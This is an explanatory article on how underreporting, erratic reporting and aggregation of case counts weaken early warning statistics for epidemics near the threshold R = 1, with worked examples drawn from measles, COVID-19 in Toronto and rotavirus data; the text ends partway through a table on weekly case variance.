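# How underreporting, aggregation and noisy case counts limit early warning of epidemics

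## What the warning statistics measure and what surveillance records

Early warning signals of epidemics are statistics that should change in a known direction before an infection becomes able to spread on its own. Researchers compute them from a time series, the number of infections at successive dates. The idea comes from the theory of dynamical systems. A system recovers from disturbances more slowly as it approaches a tipping point, which theorists call critical slowing down. Disturbances therefore accumulate, and fluctuations should grow larger and last longer. Ecologists and climate scientists looked for this pattern in collapsing ecosystems and abrupt climate shifts before epidemiologists adopted the idea.

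The review *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (Southall, Brett and colleagues, 2021) explains that warning statistics are appealing partly because nobody has to fit a model of the disease first. That helps with a new pathogen, whose infectious period and route of transmission may be unknown. But the theory mostly concerns the number of people infected at each moment, which health agencies often do not know. *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* (Southall, Tildesley and Dyson, 2020) points out that agencies collect new cases instead. Their counts include only the cases that somebody noticed, diagnosed and filed.

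### Infections below the threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections caused by one infected individual. An infection can sustain its own spread when R is above 1, the epidemic threshold. Below that, every chain of transmission eventually dies out, and the infection stays in the population only because travellers or animals keep bringing in new cases. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, call these "stuttering chains" and give as examples monkeypox, Nipah virus, H5N1 avian influenza and polio on the brink of eradication.

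The average size of such a chain depends only on R. One arrival causes R infections on average, those cause R² more, and the sum 1 + R + R² + … equals 1/(1 − R). The average is therefore two cases at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and a hundred at R = 0.99.

Measles in the United States behaved this way for years. *Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States* (Gastañaduy, Funk and colleagues, 2019) covers all 2,218 confirmed cases from 2001 to 2017, of which 573 were caught abroad. There were 490 single cases, 90 pairs and 116 outbreaks of three or more, the largest with 383 cases. These 696 chains averaged 3.2 cases each, which corresponds to an R of about 0.69. The paper's own estimates, based on the dates when patients fell ill, are close to this, at 0.56 for imported cases and 0.67 for those acquired in the country.

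A chain of transmission can continue for some time even when R is below the threshold. In a large California outbreak that began at the Disney theme parks, 40 initial cases led to 91 more, and *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* estimates R at 0.69. The formula for chain size gives a total of 40/(1 − 0.69), or 129 cases, close to the 131 that occurred.

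On November 17, 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the United States had by then recorded over 5,400 cases that year, more than double the 2025 total. A country loses the status when one viral lineage spreads there without a break for 12 months or more, according to PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico*. The serial interval of measles, the time between the onset of symptoms in a case and in the person that case infects, averages 11.1 days, so a year holds about 33 rounds of transmission. An imported case would lead to an average of 0.000005 cases in the 33rd round at R = 0.69, and about 0.03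 at R = 0.9. A year-long chain is therefore strong evidence that R has been near or above 1, though it is not quite proof that R has passed 1, because many imported cases a year give more chances for one long chain. This evidence comes too late for early warning, which would need a signal while the chains were still dying out but getting longer.

### What theory predicts for the number infected

The simplest model of this situation is the birth-death-immigration process, which population biologists devised to describe animals and epidemiologists now apply to infections. *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* (O'Dea and Drake, 2018) uses ν for the rate at which infections arrive from outside ("immigration"), λ for the rate at which each infected individual infects others ("birth"), and η for the rate at which each infection ends ("death", which here usually means recovery or isolation).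 All three events happen at random times. An infection lasts 1/η on average and causes λ new ones per unit of time while it lasts, so R = λ/η.

Two of the predictions follow from simple algebra. If m people are infected on average, arrivals and transmission add ν + λm infections per unit of time and recoveries remove ηm. These balance when m = ν/(η − λ) = (ν/η)/(1 − R). If a few extra arrivals push the number above this average, the expected excess shrinks at rate η − λ. It falls to about 37% of its initial size in a time 1/(η − λ) = 1/((1 − R)η), called the decay time. The decay time grows without limit as R approaches 1, which is what critical slowing down means mathematically.

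*Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) derives the other statistics from the model's exact solution. The variance measures the spread of the numbers around their mean. The index of dispersion is the variance divided by the mean, and the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the mean. The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each observation and the next. The table gives the formulas and their values when one infection arrives per week and infections last a week on average (ν = η = 1 per week).

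| Statistic of the number infected | Formula | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (ν/η)/(1 − R) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Variance | (ν/η)/(1 − R)² | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Index of dispersion | 1/(1 − R) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Coefficient of variation | (ν/η)^(−1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decay time | 1/((1 − R)η) | 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Autocorrelation, one week apart | exp(−(1 − R)η × 1 week) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

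The length of transmission chains explains most of the results in the table. Near the threshold, an imported infection occasionally starts a long chain that takes a long time to die out. While it lasts, high counts tend to follow one another, and the gap between quiet and busy periods widens. The coefficient of variation stays flat because the standard deviation and the mean grow in the same proportion.

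Most of the increase in variance comes as R nears the threshold of 1. The variance rises from 1 to 4 as R goes from 0 to 0.5, then from 4 to 100 as R goes from 0.5 to 0.9. If a pathogen's transmissibility climbs steadily, the variance will rise little for much of the climb.

The mean also rises and is far easier to compute. One reason to compute other statistics as well is that the mean and the variance both scale with ν, the rate of arrivals, so twice as many arrivals double them even if R has not changed. The index of dispersion, the autocorrelation and the decay time do not depend on ν. This difference matters for monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated an R of 0.30 from cases in the early 1980s, and later reports put the incidence 20 times higher than in the late 1970s. Such a rise could come from more infections from animals or from more transmission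 between people. Only the latter brings the threshold closer, and total incidence cannot distinguish the two.

These predictions assume that susceptible people never run short and that R changes very slowly. Brett and colleagues relaxed the first assumption by simulating limited populations, and found the same trends below the threshold, but weaker. In a population of 100 with immunity lasting years, the statistics hardly responded to R. The formulas also apply only when R approaches 1 from below. For example, the coefficient of variation rises when vaccination pushes an established disease down towards R = 1.

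### How a time series becomes a warning

The formulas describe averages over endless repetitions of the process at a fixed R, but a real disease has only one history, during which R may be changing. Analysts therefore use a moving window. They compute the statistic from a stretch of consecutive observations, move the window forward one step, and compute it again. This produces a new time series, such as a series of variances, that should rise if R is approaching the threshold.

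Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, used a window of 69 observations centred on each date, which covers about 16 months of weekly data or nearly six years of monthly data. A centred window includes observations from after the date it describes, so a health agency working in real time would have to use only observations up to that date. O'Dea and Drake did this with 52-week windows, computing in each the mean and the normalized second factorial moment, which is the average of x(x − 1) divided by the square of the average of x, where x is a count.

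A short window gives a noisy estimate, and a long one mixes periods with different values of R. Slowing down worsens this trade-off. At R = 0.9 in the table, the decay time is ten weeks, so 52 weekly observations span only about five decay times and contain far less information than 52 independent observations would.

Many analysts also subtract a smoothed trend from the data first, leaving only the fluctuations. Southall and colleagues report that even in slowly changing simulated epidemics, narrow smoothing windows failed to capture the fluctuations and wide ones failed to remove the trend.

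Kendall's tau is the usual score for the trend in a windowed statistic. It compares every pair of dates, counts the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtracts those in which it is lower, and divides by the number of pairs. If four successive windows give variances of 2, 3, 5 and 4, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. It depends heavily on the period over which it is calculated. A statistic that rises sharply and then declines slightly can end with a tau of zero or less. One simulation study in the review found that the variance and autocorrelation became informative only in the last two years before the estimated transition, and nobody knows during a live epidemic when those two years begin.

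Interpreting a positive tau requires knowing how often it occurs when R is not rising. Brett and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 epidemics in which R rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years and 1,000 in which it stayed at 0, and computed tau for each. They compared the two groups using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen series approaching the threshold has a higher tau than a randomly chosen one that is not. An AUC of 0.5 means the statistic is no better than guessing. Values near 1 and values near 0 both separate the groups well, but when the AUC is near 0, a falling trend gives the warning.

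With snapshot data, meaning the true number of infected individuals at successive moments, seven of their ten statistics separated the groups almost perfectly. The coefficient of variation, which in theory stays flat, did poorly on monthly snapshots. The test was easy because the comparison series had no transmission between people, though giving them a constant R of 0.5 produced qualitatively the same results. It is much harder to distinguish a series approaching the threshold from one that is changing for another reason, such as a rise in the share of cases that get reported. Southall and colleagues describe statistics that did very well when the comparison series were steady but struggled when they were changing.

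### From an infection to a weekly total

Snapshots of this kind are available for closed places such as hospitals and from occasional population surveys. Nearly everything else is covered only by case reports, which give the number of cases recorded in each reporting period. Several things have to happen before an infection is counted in a case report.

Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, estimated how many infections were lost at each step between infection and official report from March to May 2020. Of every 1,000 infections, about 834 caused symptoms. Because laboratories were rationing tests, only 362 of those people met the testing criteria. Of these, 132 contacted a doctor or a helpline, 92 were tested, 73 tested positive, and 58 were reported to Toronto Public Health. The full calculation, which accounts for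 the uncertainty in every step, gives about 18 infections per reported case, with a plausible range of 12 to 29. The reporting probability p, the chance that a true case enters the record, was therefore about 5.6%.

The least reliable figure in this calculation is the share of care-seekers who got a test. It was roughly 20% in the city's own online survey, but Desta and colleagues thought that implausibly low and took 75%, a value from the 2009 influenza pandemic, as most likely. Using 20% would have made the estimated number of infections per report three or four times as large. Antibody surveys from the same months imply about 11 infections per report, which fits 75% better than 20%, but the range of 2 to 47 leaves p very uncertain.

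Cases of other diseases go unrecorded at different stages. Only about one dengue infection in five causes symptoms, according to *Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases*. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates 1.7 illnesses for every diagnosed case of invasive *Listeria*, which is severe enough to bring most patients to a doctor, compared with about 39 for *Salmonella* and 53 for *Campylobacter*. Estimates for measles in the United States put p at around 45%. Even so, the 696 measles chains recorded from 2001 to 2017 included only 573 imported cases, so at least 123 chains had no known source abroad, although the virus could only have entered the country from abroad.

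The value of p also changes over time. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) divides the losses into under-ascertainment, which covers people who never seek care, and underreporting, which covers patients who seek care but whose illness is not diagnosed or not reported. Both tend to shrink in outbreak years, when news coverage prompts more people to see a doctor and doctors order more tests. In Toronto, the estimated number of infections per reported case fell from 28 before mid-March 2020 to 14 in April and May as the testing criteria widened, so reported cases would have doubled even if the number of infections had stayed constant.

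Even the cases that are reported enter the record late. Symptoms take days to appear, the patient may wait before seeing a doctor, and the clinic and laboratory each add a delay. Because these delays vary from case to case, infections from one week are spread over several weekly totals. A constant delay would only shift the series in time.

The last step is to add up the cases. Modellers commonly assume that a case enters the count when the infected person stops transmitting, since a diagnosis usually comes with an instruction to stay away from others. A weekly report then counts the infections that ended during the week, not the number of people infected at any moment in it. Somebody who is infectious for three weeks appears in three weekly snapshots but only one weekly report, while a Monday snapshot misses somebody infectious from Tuesday to Friday, whom that week's report includes. Even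 a perfect surveillance system would therefore not produce the numbers in the table above.

These losses create four separate problems for the warning statistics. The simplest is missing cases. If each true case has the same chance p of being recorded, independently of the others, the recorded cases are a random sample of all true cases, and their count can never exceed the true total.

Misdiagnosis and clerical error produce false cases. These can raise a count above the true number of cases, and some appear in weeks when nobody has the disease.

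Erratic reporting is the tendency of reports to come in bursts. Once doctors identify one case, they trace and test that person's contacts, so the next cases are more likely to be recorded than the first was. Statisticians call such reporting overdispersed and often model it with the negative binomial distribution. If the expected number of reports is μ, the variance is μ + μ²/φ, where a small dispersion parameter φ means very erratic reporting. In a week with 40 true cases and p = 0.25, the expected number of reports is 10. The standard deviation is 2.7 if cases are reported independently, 3.3 at φ = 100, 10.5 at φ = 1 and about 100 at φ = 0.01. At φ = 0.01, the weekly counts bear almost no resemblance to the epidemic. The model can produce more reports than there are true cases, but it always produces zero reports when there are no cases, so it cannot represent false cases reported when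 the disease is absent.

Aggregation adds cases into one count per period of length T, which loses information even if every case is reported and correctly diagnosed. The loss depends on how T compares with the serial interval. In weekly counts of measles, a case and the person it infects usually fall into different totals, one or two weeks apart. They often fall into the same total when counts are monthly, so the link between them no longer shows up as a correlation between neighboring counts.

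## Theory: what missing cases do to each statistic

The formulas for the number of people infected do not apply to case reports, so O'Dea and Drake derived new ones. They still modeled the disease as a birth-death-immigration process, but added a simple model of surveillance in which each case is recorded independently with probability p.

### From true counts to reported counts

Let n be the true number of infections that end in one reporting period. O'Dea and Drake took the statistics of n from a 2014 book by Hopcraft, Jakeman and Ridley, who simultaneously tracked the number of people still infected and the number who had stopped transmitting since the period began. Like the formulas for the number infected, these results assume a nearly constant R below 1 and no shortage of susceptible people. The model therefore does not suit diseases with widespread immunity, as Southall and colleagues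 note.

The formulas are easiest to read with a = (η − λ)T, the length of the reporting period measured in decay times:

- mean of n = νηT/(η − λ)
- n[2] = 1 + (2λ/(νa)) × (1 − (1 − e^(−a))/a)
- covariance of two counts l periods apart = (mean of n)² × (λ/ν) × (sinh(a/2)/(a/2))² × e^(−al)

Here n[2] is the normalized second factorial moment of n, the average of n(n − 1) divided by the square of the mean of n. Without transmission, cases would occur independently, so the variance of n would equal its mean and n[2] would be 1. Transmission makes cases cluster in time, which raises n[2] above 1 and the variance above the mean, since the variance equals mean + mean² × (n[2] − 1).

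A period with n cases contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs of cases, so a week with four cases contains 12. If each case is reported independently with probability p, both cases in a pair are recorded with probability p², and the average number of recorded pairs is p² times the true average. Underreporting also multiplies the square of the mean case count by p², so the ratio of the two stays the same. The same reasoning applies to pairs of cases from different weeks, so the covariance between weeks is multiplied by p² as well.

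O'Dea and Drake derive this result from the generating function, an expression in a dummy variable z that encodes the probability of every possible count. Replacing z with pz turns the function for true cases into the one for reports. The same substitution shows that the corresponding ratios for triples and larger groups of cases do not depend on p either. They checked their formulas against 100,000 simulations for each of 20 parameter sets, with R between 0.05 and 0.95, and found close agreement.

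The variance of the reports splits into two parts:

variance of reports = p × (mean of n) + p² × (variance of n − mean of n)

The part proportional to p is counting noise, which would be there even if nobody infected anybody else. The part proportional to p² comes from the slow rises and falls that transmission causes, and it provides the early warning. Halving p halves the counting noise but cuts the p² part to a quarter.

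### A worked example

Suppose one infection arrives per week (η = 1 per week), infections last a week on average (ν = 1 per week), reports are weekly (T = 1 week) and R is 0.9 (λ = 0.9 per week). Then a = 0.1 and the mean of n is 10 cases per week. The formula for n[2] gives 1 + 18 × 0.0484, or 1.87, and the variance of n is 97.1. Counting noise contributes 10 of that and slow fluctuations 87.1, so the variance of the reports is 10p + 87.1p². Slow fluctuations make up 90% of this variance when every case is reported (p = 1) and 47% when one in ten is (p = 0.1).

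O'Dea and Drake plot most of these statistics as curves for the same rates of arrival and recovery. The values in the table are calculated from their formulas and are not printed in their paper.

| Statistic of weekly reports | R = 0.5, p = 1 | R = 0.5, p = 0.1 | R = 0.9, p = 1 | R = 0.9, p = 0.5 | R = 0.9, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Variance | 3.7 | 0.22 | 97.1 | 26.8 | 1.9 |
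| Index of dispersion | 1.85 | 1.09 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.96 | 2.33 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Decay time from lag 1 alone | 0.9 weeks | 0.3 weeks | 5.7 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| Decay time from all lags | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Normalized second factorial moment | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

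At R = 0.9, the index of dispersion is 1 + 8.7p and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 81.5p/(10 + 87.1p). As the reporting probability p falls, the index falls towards 1, the value for cases with no transmission between them, and the autocorrelation falls towards zero. With the 45% reporting estimated for measles in the United States, the same epidemic would have an index of 4.9 and an autocorrelation of 0.75. With the 5.6% estimated for COVID-19 in Toronto in spring 2020, it would have an index of 1.5 and an autocorrelation of 0.31.

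A single value of either statistic is therefore ambiguous. An index of dispersion of about 1.9 fits R = 0.5 with complete reporting just as well as R = 0.9 with one case in ten reported. A lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.44 fits R = 0.6 with complete reporting or R = 0.9 with one case in ten reported.

Trends are more reliable than single values, provided p stays constant. Both statistics still rise with R at p = 0.1, but as R goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the index of dispersion rises only from 1.09 to 1.87, compared with 1.85 to 9.7 under complete reporting. Scatter can easily hide the smaller rise.

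If p changes, the trend can mislead. Suppose R stays at 0.9 while better testing raises p from 0.1 to 0.5. The mean, variance, index of dispersion and autocorrelation all rise, as they would if the threshold were getting closer. A fall in p is more dangerous because it can hide a rise in R. If R climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 while p falls from 1 to 0.1, the index of dispersion ends where it began, at about 1.9, and the average number of reports halves.

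The coefficient of variation of reports is the square root of n[2] − 1 + 1/(p × mean of n). Under complete reporting it barely changes between R = 0.5 and R = 0.9, but at p = 0.1 it falls from 2.33 to 1.37, because counting noise dominates and becomes relatively smaller as cases become more common. Brett and colleagues give essentially this explanation for an odd result in their simulations, where the coefficient of variation became a better indicator when more cases went missing. But the coefficient mostly tracks the average number of reports, so better testing would lower it too.

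Bracher and Held (2020) point out in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* that dividing the counts by p, a common correction, restores the level of the series but leaves the autocorrelations unchanged, so they remain distorted. The correction can also make other statistics less accurate. In the example with R = 0.9 and p = 0.1, multiplying every count by ten gives the right mean of 10 cases per week but an index of dispersion of 18.7, nearly double the true 9.7.

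### Pairs of cases

O'Dea and Drake propose the normalized second factorial moment as an indicator because it depends on transmission and not on the reporting probability p. In the example, it rises from 1.43 to 1.87 as R goes from 0.5 to 0.9, for any p. Physicists use the same property when they study faint light with detectors that miss many photons. *Measuring higher-order photon correlations of faint quantum light* (2021) reports that the normalized second-order moment is in most cases independent of detector losses.

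A weakness of n[2] is that, unlike the index of dispersion, it depends on the arrival rate ν. The amount by which it exceeds 1 is inversely proportional to ν. If arrivals double from one to two per week while R stays at 0.9, n[2] falls from 1.87 to 1.44, almost the same as its value at R = 0.5 with one arrival per week. More travel from an infected region could therefore hide a rise in transmission. Because the index of dispersion depends on p, comparing the two statistics helps only when an analyst knows that either arrivals or reporting has been steady.

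### Two meanings of decay time

The decay time, 1/(η − λ), does not depend on arrivals or reporting, but only one of the two methods researchers use to compute it preserves this independence.

Brett and colleagues compute the decay time from the lag-1 autocorrelation alone, as −T/ln(lag-1 autocorrelation), where T is the time between observations. This is correct for snapshots of the number infected, because the autocorrelation of snapshots is 1 at lag zero and declines exponentially from there. One further point therefore determines the whole curve.

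The autocorrelation curve is different for case counts. Counting noise adds to the variance of each week's count but not to the covariance between weeks, because whether one case is reported doesn't affect whether another is. The autocorrelation therefore drops sharply between lag 0 and lag 1, then declines slowly. Estimating the decay time from lag 1 wrongly includes the initial drop in the decay. At R = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the estimate is 1.2 weeks, when the true value is 10. Even with complete reporting it is 5.7 weeks, because the number of people who recover in a given week is a noisy measure of how many are infected.

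The lag-1 version of the decay time also adds no information about trends beyond the autocorrelation itself. When the autocorrelation is between 0 and 1, a higher value always gives a longer decay time, so the two series rise and fall together and have the same Kendall's tau.

The other method uses the rate at which the autocorrelation curve declines after lag 1. Missing cases don't change this rate, because they lower the autocorrelation at every nonzero lag by the same factor. At p = 0.1, the autocorrelations at lags of one, two and three weeks are 0.436, 0.394 and 0.357, compared with 0.840, 0.760 and 0.687 under complete reporting. In both series each value is 0.905 times the one before, which gives a decay time of −1/ln(0.905), or ten weeks.

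Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, proved the same result for a broad class of spreading processes and applied it mainly to recordings of brain cells. They write the correlation at a lag of k steps as b × m^k, where m is the average number of new events each event causes and b is a constant that depends on how much of the system is visible. Fitting this curve at many lags gives m even when b is unknown. The usual estimate uses only lag 1 and gives b × m, which is too low. In a simulated network with m = 0.9, fairly close to its threshold, observing 10% of the units lowered the lag-1 estimate to 0.31, and observing 1% lowered it to 0.05, which would suggest almost no spread.

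Wilting and Priesemann also tried this on weekly measles reports from Germany, which they expected to be nearly complete because of strict reporting rules and distinctive symptoms. On the full record, both estimates were about 0.88. When they deleted cases at random, the lag-1 estimate fell steeply, while the estimate from many lags did not change. This shows that the method works despite a real epidemic's irregularities, but it doesn't test the method on real underreporting, because deleting cases at random guarantees the independent reporting that the method assumes.

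Nuclear engineers faced this problem much earlier. Neutrons in an assembly below its critical point multiply in chains that die out, and detectors register only some of the neutrons. *Uncertainty quantification in neutron and gamma time correlation measurements* (2024) traces the standard technique, the Feynman-alpha method, to a 1956 paper by Richard Feynman and colleagues. The method starts from the ratio of the variance to the mean of the counts, which is 1 if the neutrons do not multiply. *On the Feynman-alpha Method for Reflected Fissile Assemblies* (2020) gives the excess over 1 as a constant times 1 − (1 − e^(−ατ))/(ατ), where α is the decay rate and τ is the length of the counting window. O’Dea and Drake's formula for reported cases has the same form, and p appears only in the constant. Engineers fit the constant and the decay rate separately by repeating the count with windows of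 different lengths.

### From decay time to R

We can convert a decay time into R only if we know how long an infection lasts. In the birth-death-immigration process, R = 1 − (1/η)/(decay time), where 1/η is the length of an infection. A decay time of ten weeks means R = 0.9 if infections last one week, but 0.7 if they last three.

Bracher and Held studied a model in which the expected number of new cases in each period depends on earlier counts. They found that missing cases have the same effect on the autocorrelation, multiplying it at every lag by 1 − (1 − p) × (mean of reports)/(variance of reports). In the worked example at p = 0.1, this factor is 1 − 0.9/1.87, or 0.52, which accounts for the fall from 0.84 to 0.44. They also concluded that analysts generally cannot estimate p from the series alone. For any epidemic in their model with partial reporting, there is another with complete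 reporting that has the same mean, variance and autocorrelations. The two still differ in some respects, but in simulations the version with complete reporting fitted the data about as well as the true one. The two epidemics have the same decay time but different serial intervals and values of R.

Their case study uses weekly counts of rotavirus, a cause of gastroenteritis in young children, in Berlin from 2001 to 2008. With p set to 4.3%, an estimate from an earlier study, the estimated R ranges from 0.72 in June to 1.02 in December, and the mean serial interval is 6.0 days. If the analyst wrongly assumes complete reporting, the estimated range of R becomes 0.56 to 1.00 and the serial interval 7.5 days. Ignoring missing cases makes a disease look further from the threshold than it is, mostly in the off-season. An analyst who knew the serial interval from household studies could avoid much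 of this error.

The larger practical difficulty is too little data. At p = 0.1, the autocorrelations at neighboring lags differ by about 0.04, while a correlation estimated from 52 independent observations has a typical error of about 0.14. A year of weekly reports therefore cannot reveal such a gradual decline. Missing cases leave the true decay time unchanged but weaken the correlations used to estimate it. O'Dea and Drake found similar scatter in the normalized second factorial moment in simulations where they varied reporting and transmission separately.

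Slow changes in anything other than R cause a further error. If arrivals rise over several months, counts stay high and remain correlated over long lags, whatever R is. Wilting and Priesemann warn that such drift usually makes the estimate of m too high, and they discarded series that failed their tests for it. Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, report that later versions of the method can handle regular cycles such as seasons. A steady drift in arrivals remains a problem when the method is used to detect gradual changes in R.

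### When cases do not enter the record independently

All of these results depend on how cases go missing. O’Dea and Drake also worked out what happens when the reports follow a negative binomial distribution with average p × n and dispersion parameter φ. The normalized second factorial moment of the reports then becomes

(1 + 1/φ) × (n[2] + 1/(mean of n))

The indicator still does not depend on the reporting probability p, so a change in p cannot cause a false alarm. But it now barely responds to transmission. When φ is very large, it rises only from 1.93 at R = 0.5 to 1.97 at R = 0.9, compared with 1.43 to 1.87 under independent reporting.

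This happens even though reporting is hardly erratic when φ is very large. The reports then follow a Poisson distribution, in which each true case produces p reports on average and occasionally two or more. A duplicated case forms a pair with itself, and these extra pairs account for the term 1/(mean of n). As R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the mean rises from 2 to 10 and this term falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which cancels nearly all of the rise in n[2]. The cancellation is this close only for certain reporting periods. With four-week counts, the indicator would rise from 1.41 to 1.82.

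Very few duplicates are enough to do this. At p = 0.1, the Poisson model implies that about one recorded case in twenty appears more than once. An agency also could not easily tell from the counts which model applies. At R = 0.5 and p = 0.1, a year of weekly data contains on average 1.5 pairs of reports in the same week if reporting is independent, and 2.0 if it is Poisson. An agency would do better to check its records for duplicates than to look for them in the statistics.

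Erratic reporting adds another problem through the factor 1 + 1/φ. A modest change in how unevenly doctors report would affect the indicator more than a large change in transmission. If φ drops from 10 to 5 while R stays at 0.5, the indicator rises from 2.12 to 2.31, about four times the rise from increasing R from 0.5 to 0.9 while φ stays at 10.

Negative binomial reporting does not change the decay time estimated from all lags. The reporting errors average zero and are independent from week to week, so they increase the variance without affecting the covariance between weeks. O'Dea and Drake argue that the same holds for many other models in which the expected number of reports is proportional to the true number of cases. But the decay time can be impossible to measure in practice, because the added variance shrinks the autocorrelations. At R = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the lag-1 autocorrelation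 is 0.41 at φ = 100, 0.21 at φ = 1 and 0.004 at φ = 0.01, and the last value is indistinguishable from zero in any surveillance record.

Wilting and Priesemann list the conditions under which their proof works, and real surveillance can break each of them. Reporting in one week must not influence reporting in another, but contact tracing links them. The chance of being reported must stay constant during the period studied, but it changed in Toronto as testing widened. Observation must not alter the spread of the disease, but doctors tell the patients they diagnose to stay at home. Suppose R would be 0.9 if nobody were diagnosed, and a diagnosed patient infects half as many people as an undiagnosed one. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 would then lower R from 0.86 to 0.68. Even a statistic unaffected by p itself would correctly change, because transmission would have changed along with reporting.

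Missing cases may also be concentrated in particular places. Bracher and Held mention doctors and hospitals that systematically fail to report. In the extreme case, an agency records every case in a tenth of the chains of transmission and none in the rest. The recorded cases then form a complete birth-death-immigration process with a tenth of the arrivals, so the formulas apply with 0.1ν in place of ν. At R = 0.9, the index of dispersion stays at 9.7 and the lag-1 autocorrelation at 0.84, as with complete reporting, but the normalized second factorial moment rises from 1.87 to 9.7. If the agency then extended its coverage to half of all chains, that moment would fall to 2.7, and the disease would appear to be moving away from the threshold.

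This reverses the earlier ranking of the statistics. The normalized second factorial moment is safer when individual cases go missing at random, and the index of dispersion is safer when whole outbreaks do. Most surveillance systems lose cases in both ways, so changes in coverage will affect both statistics to some degree. Neither kind of loss affects the decay time from all lags, so it is the most robust of these statistics in theory, but it needs the longest record.

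False cases make the normalized second factorial moment depend on p again. If they arrive independently at a constant average rate, the indicator's excess over 1 is multiplied by the square of the genuine share of reports. With R = 0.9, p = 0.1 and one false report per week for every genuine one, the indicator drops from 1.87 to 1.22. Raising p to 0.5 would lift the genuine share from one half to five sixths and the indicator to 1.60, with no change in transmission. These false cases don't change the decay time, because they are uncorrelated between weeks. But false cases often come from another infection with similar symptoms. O'Dea and Drake give the example of measles and rubella, which doctors frequently confuse. Rubella outbreaks would add correlations to the measles record that decay at rubella's rate.

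## Theory: what adding cases into weeks or months does

Two successive snapshots of the number infected are similar partly because they include some of the same people. Two weekly counts have no cases in common, so they are similar only because both depend on how many people were infected at the time. Each count also has its own random variation. Even if exactly ten people were infected at every moment and infections lasted a week on average, the weekly number of recoveries would vary, with a mean and variance of 10.

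### Why variance can fall near elimination

The 2020 paper by Southall and colleagues builds a theory on this randomness. It treats new cases as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a rate that may change over time. The rate depends on the average numbers of infected and susceptible people. The number of cases in a period then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance should therefore rise as cases become more common before a disease emerges, and fall as they become rarer before elimination. Critical slowing down instead predicts that the variance of the number of people infected should rise as elimination approaches.

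They checked this in a simulated population of 10,000, where infections lasted five days on average and people could catch the disease again after recovering. In two scenarios, R fell steadily from 5 to 0 over 500 days, through social distancing in one and vaccination in the other. In a third, R rose from about 0.6 to 1.2 while occasional infections arrived from outside. Across 500 simulated epidemics per scenario, the variance of the number infected rose before the threshold in all three. The variance of daily new cases rose before emergence but fell before elimination.

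In the social distancing scenario, Kendall's tau for the variance separated these epidemics from stable ones with an AUC near 1 for the number infected and near 0 for new cases. Both values mean that the statistic separates the two groups almost perfectly, but the trends run in opposite directions. An analyst who applied the theory for current infections to case reports would therefore conclude that a disease close to elimination was not approaching the threshold.

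If the variance equals the mean, it also gives no information beyond the mean. The same is true of the coefficient of variation, which for a Poisson distribution is one divided by the square root of the mean. Under Southall and colleagues' own theory, a rising coefficient of variation in case counts shows only that cases are falling. They nevertheless recommend it as an indicator of disease elimination because it rose in every type of data they tried.

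### When the Poisson argument holds

The Poisson argument includes counting noise, which is the part of the variance proportional to p, but leaves out slow random fluctuations in the rate itself, which are the part proportional to p².

The missing part can be added for the social distancing scenario. The 2021 review by Southall and colleagues uses a linear approximation, which assumes that fluctuations are small compared with the average. It implies that the variance of the number infected is N/R, where N is the population size. The same approximation gives the variance of the cases reported in T days, a formula that neither paper prints:

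variance of reports = p × ηNT(1 − 1/R) + p² × η²NT² × f × (2 − R)/R

Here η is the recovery rate, 0.2 per day, and f = 2(b − 1 + e^(−b))/b² with b = (R − 1)ηT. The factor f is close to 1 when the reporting period is much shorter than the fluctuations last, and close to 0 when it is much longer. The table gives results with R held constant at each value.

| Statistic | R = 5 | R = 2 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
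| Average number infected | 8,000 | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| Variance of number infected | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,333 |
| Variance of daily cases, Poisson argument | 1,600 | 1,000 | 333 |
| Variance of daily cases, with slow fluctuations | 1,413 | 1,000 | 597 |
| Variance of weekly cases, Poisson argument | 11,200 | 7,000 | 2,333 |
| Variance of weekly cases, with slow fluctuations | 7,747 | 7,000 | 14,262 |
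| The same, with one case in ten reported | 1,085 | 700 | 353 |

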